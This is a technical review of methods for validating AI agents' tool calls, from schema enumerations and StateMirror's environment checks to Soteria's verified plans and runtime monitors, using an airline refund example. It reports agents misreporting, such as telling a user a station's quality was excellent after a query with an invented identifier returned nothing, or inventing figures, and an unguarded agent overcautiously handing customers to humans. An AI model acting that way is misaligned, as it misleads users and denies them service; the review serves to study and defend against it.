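Some rules exist only in a tool's written description. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for testing tool calls, first applies the schema's rules, then has a second language model judge whether each value makes sense. This second check can catch errors such as "Apple Inc." in a field called `symbol`. The harness should record the result as a model's judgment, because it is less certain than a program's comparison.

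A rejection is most useful if it shows the model what would have been valid. In the tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, all 113 rejections by a schema validator named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values. All 14 rejections by the services themselves contained only the text "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what to correct.

### Invented identifiers and empty results

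Unlike reservation numbers, which have a recognisable form, the identifiers in many databases are arbitrary codes that a model cannot derive from ordinary language. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a case from the development of a factory analytics system. A user asked for quality problems at the bonding station, and the model queried the database for a station called BOND-1. The station's code was S4, so the query returned no rows. The agent read the empty result as "no failures recorded" and reported that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

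Chethan then measured how often this happens. The experiment used twelve analytics tools and simulated data for six industries, including aerospace, pharmaceuticals and warehousing. There were 72 questions, one per tool and industry, phrased as a production manager might ask them. The model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question under two conditions. In the free-text condition, identifiers were plain strings. In the constrained condition, they were enumerations that the software generated from the factory's configuration file, with information about each item attached.

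With free text, the model fabricated the identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43 percent). The rate ranged from 33 percent in warehousing to 50 percent in pharmaceuticals and in food and beverage. It typically invented identifiers that look like real equipment codes, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 and CNC-BAY-A. With the enumerations, the model fabricated none, and all 72 results were correct, compared with 14 for free text.

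The absence of fabricated stations follows from the design, because an enumeration of existing stations excludes BOND-1. The 72 correct results are more informative, since the model could still have picked S3 instead of S4. But even if the questions are independent, 72 successes in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 4 percent, and the 43 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In five of the six factories, the model had only six stations to choose from.

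The experiment covers only one model, and Chethan, who built the simulation and wrote the configurations, warns against generalising the 43 percent. The constrained condition changed both the enumeration and the attached information, and no condition simply listed the valid codes in the prompt. The reported counts are also inconsistent. According to the text, 27 of the 31 fabricated identifiers produced empty results, but the results table counts 27 empty results separately from the 31. If the text is right, 27 of the 72 runs have no stated outcome.

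Li, Guo and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of enumeration alone. They tested twelve models on live commercial services and changed only the schema. One search parameter took a department name, and its description gave a single example, "executive". The models missed the accepted term in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the accepted values in an enumeration, the models never missed it in 89 attempts. Without an enumeration, the models failed 2 and 8 percent of the time on two other parameters, whose descriptions included more of the accepted values. A full list in the description may therefore be enough for a model to choose a valid value, but a program can't enforce a description.

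Agents rarely recover after a wrong value produces an empty result. The agent retried with a different value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with no rows, and it never found the right one. When looking for people in information security, models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it". In 41 percent of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12 percent it invented a figure.

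Such gaps are common in published interfaces. Among 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services, only 7.5 percent declared an enumeration of allowed values, and 15.2 percent declared any constraint that a program could check. The researchers work for or with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the live services, but the count of public descriptions does not depend on that platform. A developer who connects an agent to an outside service will often have to write the enumeration. The developer should also treat an empty result from a filtered search as inconclusive until a lookup confirms that the filter value exists.

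### StateMirror's check of the environment

An enumeration works when someone can list the valid values in advance. That is hard for a coding agent, because it changes the files it works with, and its tool calls are often shell commands or short programs with no fixed set of parameters. The harness can still work out the conditions a command depends on and check them before running it.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define a hallucinated tool call as one that assumes something false about its environment. For a proposed action a in state s, let φ(a) be the conditions that the action needs, and let ψ(p, s) be the result of testing condition p. The set of violated conditions is

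H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

and the call is hallucinated if this set is not empty. By this definition, refunding RES123 before its cancellation would count, as would opening a file that does not exist.

The researchers examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes software bugs, and found at least one hallucinated call in 1,931 of them (43.9 percent). The rate was 46.6 percent among the 3,560 runs that failed at their task and 32.3 percent among the successful ones, so the overall rate depends on the mix of runs. Of the 120,801 calls in these runs, 9,595 were hallucinated, about 8 percent. Wrong file paths and wrong assumptions about Python packages accounted for 85 percent of the cases. The runs come from a corpus published in 2024, so newer models may do better.

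StateMirror sits in the harness and handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. It converts the action, whether a shell command or a structured tool call, into a common format, and reads any Python script that the command would run.
2. It parses the command and code to extract conditions such as `file_exists`, `importable` and `symbol_defined`.
3. It tests each condition by reading the files and installed packages, without running the action.
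4. If a condition is false, it returns a warning that names the mismatch.

For example, if an agent proposes a script containing `from dvc import DVC`, StateMirror finds that the package `dvc` exists but defines nothing called `DVC`, and warns that the import will fail. If StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the action and records the uncertainty.

The researchers tested the StateMirror detector on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had labelled 1,401 of these actions as hallucinated. StateMirror flagged 1,075 actions, 1,011 of them correctly, for a precision (the share of warnings that are right) of 0.940. It missed 390 hallucinated actions, for a recall (the share of hallucinated actions that it finds) of 0.722. Most misses occurred because the parser failed to extract conditions, such as those hidden in command-line options.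 The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models acting as judges reached a precision of 0.694 and a recall of 0.535, with a median time of 17.7 seconds. However, the judges saw only a summary of the files and could not look anything up.

The 64 false alarms came mainly from files that the action itself or an earlier step would create, text mistaken for a file path, and temporary conditions that the researchers could not reconstruct. An airline's harness could raise the first kind of false alarm if it checked the refund before `Cancel-Resv` had run. The reservation would still be active, so the check would reject a refund that was about to become valid. The check therefore has to run immediately before each call, after the previous one has finished.

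Precision also depends on how common bad calls are. More than half of the benchmark's actions were hallucinated, whereas in ordinary use most actions are fine, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Even so, in a live trial of 3,829 actions, StateMirror gave 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed at once when the harness ran them anyway.

Blocking an action requires more caution than warning about it, because an agent may run a failing command on purpose to see the error. In blocking mode, StateMirror stops an action only if the violated condition is strictly necessary, such as the existence of a file to be read. It does not block an action over a missing file that the action is meant to create or a missing package inside existing tests. Shan and colleagues restarted 79 runs with blocking on, each from the point where a mismatch was detected. Average time fell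 by 15.8 percent and token use by 11.8 percent. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with blocking and 48 without it.

### Comparing the model's claims with the call

All five levels allow a refund for RES118 when the customer asked about RES123, because the call itself is valid. To reject it, the server needs a record of what the customer requested. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a check that uses such a record and also makes the model commit to a statement of what the call will do.

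Alongside each call, the model fills in a form that states the purpose of the action, the tool, the expected effect, the policy rules it relies on, the level of risk and any untrusted text that influenced it. For the refund, the form might state that the action will pay $240 for RES123. The server treats these statements as unproven claims and compares them with the call's parameters, known as the payload, and with its own records of the request, the policy and the tools. For a numerical limit, the rule is

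payload ≤ claim ≤ limit in the recorded request

A call for $310 with a claim of $240 fails the first inequality. If both the call and the claim give $310 but the request covers only $240, the second inequality fails.

The check denies a call if the explanation contradicts an important fact, such as the amount or the reservation. If there is uncertainty, missing evidence or an understated risk, it sends the call to a person for review. If everything matches and the action isn't high-risk, it allows the call. The server then combines this verdict with those of its ordinary access and safety controls and applies the strictest, so a persuasive explanation can't unlock an action that the other controls forbid. The method doesn't depend on the explanation being the model's real reason, because it tests only claims about the action that the server can verify.

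Zhu and Wang compared four versions of the check, each on 68 test cases. In the 48 "hard" cases, the call or the claim contradicted a fact on the server. In the 16 "soft" cases, the evidence was uncertain or incomplete, and in the 4 "aligned" cases, everything was consistent. Any call that the check did not deny went to a part of the server that creates a draft for approval, and no draft was executed. The main metric is the share of hard cases forwarded to that stage, which should be zero. Two others are the shares of soft and aligned cases that became drafts, which should both be 100 percent. The last, fact-reference resolvability, is the share of all cases in which the form is valid and its digests (short codes computed from a record's contents) correctly identify the current records of the request, the policy and the payload.

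| Version | Hard cases forwarded | Soft cases drafted | Aligned cases drafted | Fact references resolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any free-text justification | 48 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 68 |
| Schema only | 44 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 68 |
| Payload binding | 28 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 68 |
| Full verification | 0 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 44 of 68 |

The schema-only version tests whether the form is complete and well formed, and it stopped only the 4 malformed cases. Payload binding also compares the claimed tool, operation, reservation and amounts with the call. It still forwarded 28 hard cases, because their faults lay in facts that it does not compare, such as the recorded request, the policy rules and the source of untrusted text. That gap would matter in an airline's system, where the same model writes both the call and the claim. If it confuses RES118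 with RES123 in both, the two will agree, and only a comparison with the server's record of the request, which full verification includes, can expose the mistake. (The zeros in the last column reflect the design, since the weaker versions do not resolve these references at all.)

These results show that the software implements its own rules. Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases and derived the correct verdicts from the same rules that the full version applies, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it would handle mistakes or attacks they did not foresee. In a separate test with 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, even the weakest version approved none of the attacks immediately, because they used high-risk tools that always required review. The full version denied these attacks instead of sending them to review. Zhu and Wang are affiliated with Accentrust,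 which maintains the software that the check builds on.

Some models also have trouble filling in the form. In a trial with four hosted models, two produced a valid form in all 24 first attempts, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B did so in 2 of 24. Feedback on errors did not reliably help. Across the four models, 8 attempts went from the correct verdict to a wrong one after feedback, and only 3 went from wrong to correct. The approach also depends on recording the request correctly. If the software that turns "refund my Miami trip" into a reservation number wrongly picks RES118, the server will deny the correct refund and allow the wrong one.

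### What tight limits cost

A list drawn from a lookup can become outdated once the harness writes it into the schema. If the customer books another flight during the conversation, the model cannot name the new reservation until the harness rebuilds the list. Chethan's system uses one version of the factory's configuration for a whole session so that answers given at different times refer to the same equipment. That suits a factory whose stations rarely change, but an airline should refresh the list before every request to the model. A reservation that stays on the list after a refund is a less serious error because the check on the current state catches it.

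Limits can also exclude legitimate values. A cap of $2,000 blocks the refund of a family's $2,600 booking, and a list of two payment methods can leave out the bank transfer that a customer with an expired card needs. A rejection exposes the problem, but the harm is harder to see if the model picks the nearest value on the list. Li, Guo and colleagues found this in a car search whose description read "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. Asked for certified cars, models chose `used` in 23 of 23 attempts, and the search returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind without any error. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade. Their automated test could not detect it, because recognizing the mistake requires knowing the original request. The downgrades disappeared when the third value was included in an enumeration.

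The number of values a schema can list is also limited. A comparison published by dottxt, a vendor of structured-output software, gives OpenAI's limit as 1,000 enumerated values. A developer's forum post, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, shows an earlier cap of 500, which the developer's schema exceeded by 20. An airline has too many reservations to list, and even a thousand codes would take up much of the prompt. If an agent serves one customer, the account lookup keeps the list short. An agent for airline staff could first call a search tool, and the harness would then accept only the reservation numbers that the search returned. Chethan claims that models choose equally well from longer lists, but the largest factory in the experiment had 14 stations.

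An option such as `none_of_these` lets the model decline, though small models may not use it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. Each model had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None", and no tool was suitable in half of the 400 test items. Compared with free answers, restricting the output to these eleven options improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of model and language. However, it lowered the share of correct refusals in four of them, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not significantly raise it in the other two.

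Part of that loss comes from the length of the answer, since the restricted model could not include an explanation. Lee therefore added a condition in which the model answered freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in English, switching from one free line to the fixed list raised correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43.0 percent but cut correct refusals from 59.0 to 35.5 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, from about 38 to 39 percent, but the errors shifted from missed calls to unwarranted ones, which are worse for an agent that can issue refunds. In Korean, however, the same change raised the smallest model's correct refusals by 19.5 points, mostly because its free one-line answers had often been unreadable.

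Larger models may decline more reliably, which a developer can test with requests that no tool or value fits. If the model calls a tool anyway, the harness can first prompt it, in a separate step with unconstrained output, to say whether any option applies, and offer the list only if it answers yes. The harness should also log each use of `none_of_these` with the customer's request, because repeated uses for the payment method would show that the list lacks bank transfer.

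## Checking a plan before it runs and each call before it executes

Limits on a call's parameters can't enforce the airline's rule that the agent must check whether a flight has been flown before cancelling it, because that rule covers more than one call. Static verification examines the whole plan before the agent acts, while runtime monitoring examines each proposed call, along with the earlier calls, just before the harness runs it.

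### Plan forms and what a program can check in them

| Plan form | What a verifier can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List of tool calls | Whether the tools exist, and the order of the calls | The list has no alternative path if a check fails |
| Graph with conditions | The rules on every path, missing branches and dead ends | The graph must exist before the agent acts |
| Code | Anything provable about a program, including its calculations | Loops need extra annotations, and proofs can fail |

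A plain list of steps can't express what the agent should do if `Hours-Diff` returns 26, and the `only_if` field in the cancellation schema only lets the harness skip a step. In a graph, the refusal has its own path, which a verifier can check like any other.

Code can also repeat a step for every reservation on an account. No verifier can decide what an arbitrary program will do, so whoever writes a loop usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Dantas and colleagues describe work in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, along with the conditions the verifier needs. The best system they report completed 86 percent of the proofs on a benchmark, but the benchmark used ordinary programs, so the result is not direct evidence about agents' plans.

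Plan length also limits verified systems. According to the survey, they handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software engineering or web tasks can take from 50 to more than 500. Longer plans tend to involve more facts, and a model checker, which explores every state that a system can reach, has to cover combinations of those facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Some graph checks avoid this growth. AgentProof, a tool that compares a workflow graph with a small automaton for each rule, handled graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55 percent broke a rule about human approval. But it needs a workflow that a developer has fixed in advance.

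A runtime monitor does about the same small amount of work for each action however long the task runs, but it can't check calls the model hasn't generated yet. For agents that plan as they go, Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend runtime monitoring and call static verification "structurally inapplicable". That judgement is too strong for agents that can write a short plan before they act. In He and colleagues' system, Soteria, the model writes a new plan for the verifier at each turn of the conversation. The typical plan has about eight states, so Soteria works within the limit on plan length rather than removing it.

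### Tool contracts and policy specifications

Soteria uses two kinds of rules, one of which is the tool contract. A tool contract covers one call, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. For `Cancel-Resv`, the precondition could require a valid reservation number, and the postcondition could require the returned reservation to have the status "cancelled". Limits on parameter values belong in the preconditions.

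A policy specification covers a sequence of calls and takes the form of a logical formula over the trace. The flown rule becomes

∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

In words, for every call c to `Cancel-Resv` there must be an earlier call c′ to `No-Flown` on the same reservation, and it must have returned true. The refund rule is

∀c : Refund-Resv. ∃c′ : Get-Resv. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

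where the arrow ⇝ means that the amount depends on data from the lookup.

### How the verifier rejects a cancellation plan

The model writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python. Soteria treats the plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose states are stages of the task and whose transitions make at most one tool call each. A guard is a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, and the plan may take a transition only if its guard holds. He and colleagues give an example for RES123 that looks reasonable but omits the flown check:

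| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `resv` = result of `Get-Resv` | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | `hrs` = result of `Hours-Diff` | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if `hrs` ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | `Cancel-Resv` | DONE |

The verifier can't know what the tools will return, so it reasons about all possible results at once. For each state s it builds a formula Σ(s), called the symbolic state, that describes everything that could be true when the plan arrives there. A transition from s to s′ with guard g and a call r = a(v) adds the guard and the tool's postcondition Qₐ:

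Σ(s′) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Qₐ(v, r)

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". At DO_CANCEL, the symbolic state contains the postconditions of `Get-Resv` and `Hours-Diff`, plus the condition `hrs` ≤ 24.

Soteria then uses Dafny to try to prove that the plan satisfies three sets of conditions. For tool contracts, the symbolic state and the guard must together imply the precondition Pₐ of each call:

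Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

For progress, each state before the end must be reachable, which means that Σ(s) contains no contradiction. At every branch, at least one guard must also hold:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The cancellation plan passes this test because every value of `hrs` is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written `hrs` < 24 for one branch and `hrs` > 24 for the other, the plan would get stuck for a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago, and the verifier would reject it.

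To check policy specifications, the verifier must track earlier calls. It does this with "ghost state", bookkeeping variables that exist only in the proof: a step counter, a log of calls to each tool that a rule mentions, and a map from each variable to the tools whose results contributed to it. The verifier translates the condition c′ ≺ c into a comparison of step numbers, and each rule into an assertion that must hold wherever the plan can end.

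The cancellation plan can end in two places. At NOT_PERMITTED, the log for `Cancel-Resv` is empty, so the flown rule holds trivially. At DONE, that log has one entry, and the rule requires a matching entry in the log for `No-Flown`, but the `No-Flown` log is empty. Dafny reports the failed assertion, and Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs, with a message that identifies the flown rule.

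To repair the plan, the model has to add a call to `No-Flown` and a guard on its result, with a path on which the agent declines. The call alone would not be enough, because the rule also requires the result to be true, and the symbolic state would still allow it to be false.

The refund rule would allow some incorrect refunds. The map in the ghost state records only that the result of `Get-Resv` contributed to the amount, so a plan that doubled the amount from the lookup would pass. The map also doesn't distinguish between two calls to the same tool. A plan that looked up both of the customer's reservations and then refunded RES123 with the $310 paid for RES118 would satisfy the encoding that He and colleagues describe. To exclude both errors, someone would have to write a rule that the refund equals the amount paid for the reservation being refunded.

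The proofs also depend on the contracts being accurate. If the real `No-Flown` sometimes returns true for a customer who has flown, a verified plan can still cancel the wrong reservation.

### Repairing a plan and reusing its parts

When verification fails, Soteria sends the model the error with advice on fixing that type of fault. The model then tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. A library of sub-plans makes this easier. Each covers a standard procedure, such as cancellation or refund, and has its own contract. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool without repeating its internal steps.

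He and colleagues compared planning with and without the library of sub-plans on airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, versus 38 of 60 without it. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3 to 48.5 percent. Without the library, models often failed to fix a policy violation even after several retries, because the fix required a redesign. With it, most remaining failures were syntax errors in the plan.

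If no attempt passes every check, Soteria proceeds with the plan that passed the most checks and warns the model about the rules that remain unproven. An auditor therefore can't assume that a plan was fully verified just because the run used Soteria.

### Checking each call at runtime

A verified plan doesn't bind the model that carries it out. In Soteria's default mode, the software shows the model a list of the plan's remaining steps and shortens it as results arrive, but the model can still call any tool. For example, if `Hours-Diff` returns 26, the software removes the cancellation branch and leaves only the refusal.

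Before each call, a monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the relevant policy rules. Suppose the model calls `Cancel-Resv` straight after the lookup. The extended trace contains a cancellation but no flown check, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to run `No-Flown` first. Once `No-Flown` returns true, the cancellation passes. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover, because it works with actual values, and its running time is negligible compared with the model's.

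After the call, the monitor checks the postcondition. If `Cancel-Resv` returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria stops the whole run, because the contract is false and any proof that relied on it is invalid.

Blocking individual calls can't enforce every rule. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. No single call violates this rule, because the agent might still read the file later. Static verification can reject a plan before it runs if some path ends without the read. The monitor can only detect the omission when the agent tries to finish.

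For high-stakes work, Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that a fully verified plan allows at its current state. This makes the agent less helpful. If a customer wants RES123 cancelled and also asks about RES456, the default mode lets the agent look up RES456 during the cancellation, while strict mode blocks this harmless lookup.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent converses with a simulated customer, and on 43 file, document and terminal tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with four baselines. One baseline's only safeguard was the policy in its prompt. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) applied formal rules at runtime.

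A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule. The table gives the success rate for the best baseline and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
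| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Conformance, the share of tasks with no violation, was 100 percent for Soteria in every case. No baseline exceeded 93 percent.

The most persuasive result is the increase in task completion, which doesn't depend on the conformance measure. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 percent of retail tasks without safeguards, even when violations are ignored, and 90.4 percent with Soteria. The unguarded agent often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one. A plan that specified the next action seems to have corrected this excessive caution.

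Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain for the smallest model. The main figures come from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent success and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Soteria costs more in conversations because the model plans again at every turn. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents without safeguards. With Claude Opus 4.6, it cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without. On Toolathlon, where each task needs one plan, the cost for Opus fell from 97 cents to 43 with Soteria.

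To find out which parts of the system mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Static verification added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
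| Runtime monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Out of 50 tasks, static verification raised the number that conformed by three for GPT-5.4-mini and by one for Gemini 3 Flash. The gains were probably small because the models were free to depart from the verified plan. The monitor accounts for nearly all of the improvement in conformance. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the final success rate the monitor could achieve alone.

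### What the conformance score measures

The monitor and the score use the same rules, so if the monitor works, no violation can appear in the results. A score of 100 percent therefore shows that the software enforces its formulas, but not whether those formulas capture the airline's policy. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the runs behind the scores had already helped shape the rules.

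Some of the published formulas still appear too permissive. According to the airline's policy, compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay. In the retail rules, the payment method for a return must come from the customer's profile or from the order. As printed, the formula is satisfied whenever the agent has looked up the order, whatever payment method it uses, and another rule already requires that lookup. (The published list abbreviates the formulas, so the working versions may be stricter.)

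The method does not cover every rule, because the researchers formalised only those that a program can enforce over tool calls. For example, a customer's confirmation arrives as a message rather than a tool call, and none of the 24 airline rules requires one before a cancellation.

The choice of rules matters most on Toolathlon. If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded and 8 with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 7 unguarded and 4 with Soteria, while GPT-5.4-mini did equally well either way and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with Soteria. The most common violations were writing a file without looking at the folder first or without reading the result back afterward. Opus completed 8 tasks without violations when guarded by Soteria and 5 when unguarded, so a company that regards these checks as essential should prefer Soteria, but one that considers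 them good habits might prefer the 13 unguarded completions.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

Soteria requires the model to write its plan in a formal language. Another approach starts with a plan in English and has a language model translate it into one. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested this approach on a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a given plan is valid.

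The language model writes a Kripke structure, which lists the possible states, the transitions between them and the facts that hold in each state. It also writes the goal in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, in which F(goal) means that the goal eventually holds. In the translation, each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, each action becomes a change to those variables that happens only if the action's preconditions hold, and a counter keeps the actions in order. NuSMV, an established model checker, then determines whether the plan reaches the goal. If the language model's output contains a syntax error, the verdict is "unknown".

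| Model and method | Unknown | Accuracy, unknowns left out | Accuracy, unknowns counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

Ramani and colleagues leave unknown verdicts out of their accuracy figures. The last column, calculated from their numbers, shows how much that choice matters. An agent's harness, however, has to do something with a plan even when the checker returns no verdict. If it blocks every such plan, it will stop some good ones, and if it runs them, the check provides no protection. The harness should at least record "unknown" separately from "fail", since a syntax error is not evidence that the plan breaks a rule.

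Both models were more accurate when they judged the plan directly, and GPT-5 took about a third as long as it did with the formal check. The formal check does produce a file that a person can inspect and a repeatable verdict on it, but that verdict applies only to the translation. Suppose a translator encodes `Cancel-Resv` but omits its requirement for a successful flown check. NuSMV would then correctly find that the faulty plan, as translated, reaches its goal. Ramani and colleagues saw cases in which GPT-5's translation passed but did not fully reflect the original plan.

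Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors than the two in this study, which would reduce the unknowns but would not ensure that the translation is faithful. In the PlanBench experiment, the language model wrote both the formal version of the plan and the goal for every case, and no one checked either. Soteria avoids the translation problem because the model's plan is already formal, and people review the rules once for many tasks.

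### Rule monitors, solvers and model judges

The airline results of He and colleagues allow a rough comparison of ways to check calls at runtime, measured by the percentage of tasks with no violation.

| Check before each call | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 58 | 58 | 82 |
| Model judge (NeMo Guardrails) | 76 | 62 | 60 | 82 |
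| Rule monitor (AgentSpec) | 84 | 76 | 62 | 86 |
| Contract monitor (ABC) | 90 | 54 | 52 | 84 |
| Soteria | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model judge can check things that nobody has written formal rules for, such as whether a customer really agreed to a charge. Its verdicts are less reliable, and in this test the judge was the same model as the agent, so the two may have missed the same errors. The judge made no difference to conformance for Opus and very little for Haiku.

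A rule monitor always returns the same verdict for the same trace, but it can enforce only what its rule format can express. That may be why AgentSpec and ABC fell short of 100 percent. But He and colleagues also configured the competing systems and scored them against Soteria's rules.

Solver-based systems convert the rules into logic and use an automated solver to find values that satisfy them. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues describe, does this while the model generates a call, so the model produces a compliant call instead of receiving a rejection. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of evidence for perfect conformance in closed domains as very low, because the evidence comes from two studies in narrow settings.

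### Writing the rules and finding errors in them

He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark formalising the policies, mostly reading the policy and checking formulas that a language model had drafted. They ended up with 24 rules for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. An airline could reuse its rules for every cancellation, so the initial effort is modest for a stable procedure with many customers. It is harder to justify for a task that an agent will perform once. The time estimate also comes from the people who designed the rule language, so others may need longer.

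A person needs to review drafts because they are often wrong in ways that a syntax check can't detect. In one study that Dantas and colleagues report, language models correctly translated 44.4 percent of requirements into temporal logic on their own, and 86.1 percent when a user could clarify ambiguous parts.

In *interwhen* (2026), a language model reads a policy document before the agent runs and writes a verifier for each rule, along with a map of the tool calls that should trigger it. For a rule about where refunds may go, it generates a function that compares the original payment source with the refund target, and the harness runs the function before `cancel_order`. The system can also generate verifiers in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that each one matches its formal specification. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step from the policy document to that specification,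 so it wouldn't catch a misreading of the policy.

One way to find such misreadings is to formalise the policy twice and look for disagreements. *MANTRA* (2026) does this when building tests of agents' compliance. It converts a model of how the tools and procedures work, and a separate set of checks on the trace, into formulas for Z3, a solver. The solver then searches, up to a fixed number of steps, for a trace on which the two disagree. For the airline's compensation rule, comparing the loose formula with a stricter one could return a trace in which the agent pays $100 per passenger for a delay, and a person could see at once which formula was wrong. The method misses any rule that both versions leave out, so someone still has to go through the policy clause by clause.

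### Blocking in the middle of a transaction

Correctly blocking a call can still leave a customer worse off. Suppose the airline requires a manager's approval for refunds above $2,000. An agent cancels a family's $2,600 booking, as the rules allow, and then requests the refund. The monitor blocks the request, leaving the family with neither the flights nor the money.

Static verification can prevent this if the rules are complete. If the refund tool's precondition included the $2,000 limit, the verifier would reject the plan because nothing in the symbolic state guarantees that the amount is below the limit. But the model could still repair the plan by checking the amount after the cancellation and stopping if it is too high. Adding a rule that every cancellation must be followed by a refund would make that repair fail too, so the plan would have to check the amount before cancelling anything.

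Agents without a verified plan often recover poorly when an action is blocked. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs on airline and retail tasks. In one version of the agent, a verifier compared each proposed action with the policy and sent rejected actions back for revision. The verifier intervened in up to 94 percent of runs, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation. After an intervention, the success rate ranged from 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex retail tasks. Verification also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

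These results provide little evidence about strict enforcement by a program. The verifier was the same small model as the agent, and after three rejected attempts the harness ran the last proposal anyway. Many of the violations involved invented user identifiers, which a program could have caught by comparing them with earlier lookups. Sah and colleagues do show that a weak model may not find a permitted route from a rejection message alone.

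The ablation of Soteria suggests that blocking does not have to reduce the number of completed tasks when the agent has a plan to return to. Adding the monitor left total completions at 62 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and raised them from 54 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. However, the models were stronger than those in the other study, so the plan may not fully explain the result.

Even a verified plan can stop halfway, such as when the refund service fails after the cancellation has gone through. A developer should put every check that might end in a refusal before the first irreversible action, and decide in advance what happens if a later step fails. For the family's booking, the harness could hold the seats until the refund succeeds. If the airline's system doesn't allow that, the harness should pass the case to an employee, along with the trace showing that the cancellation went through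 but the refund did not.

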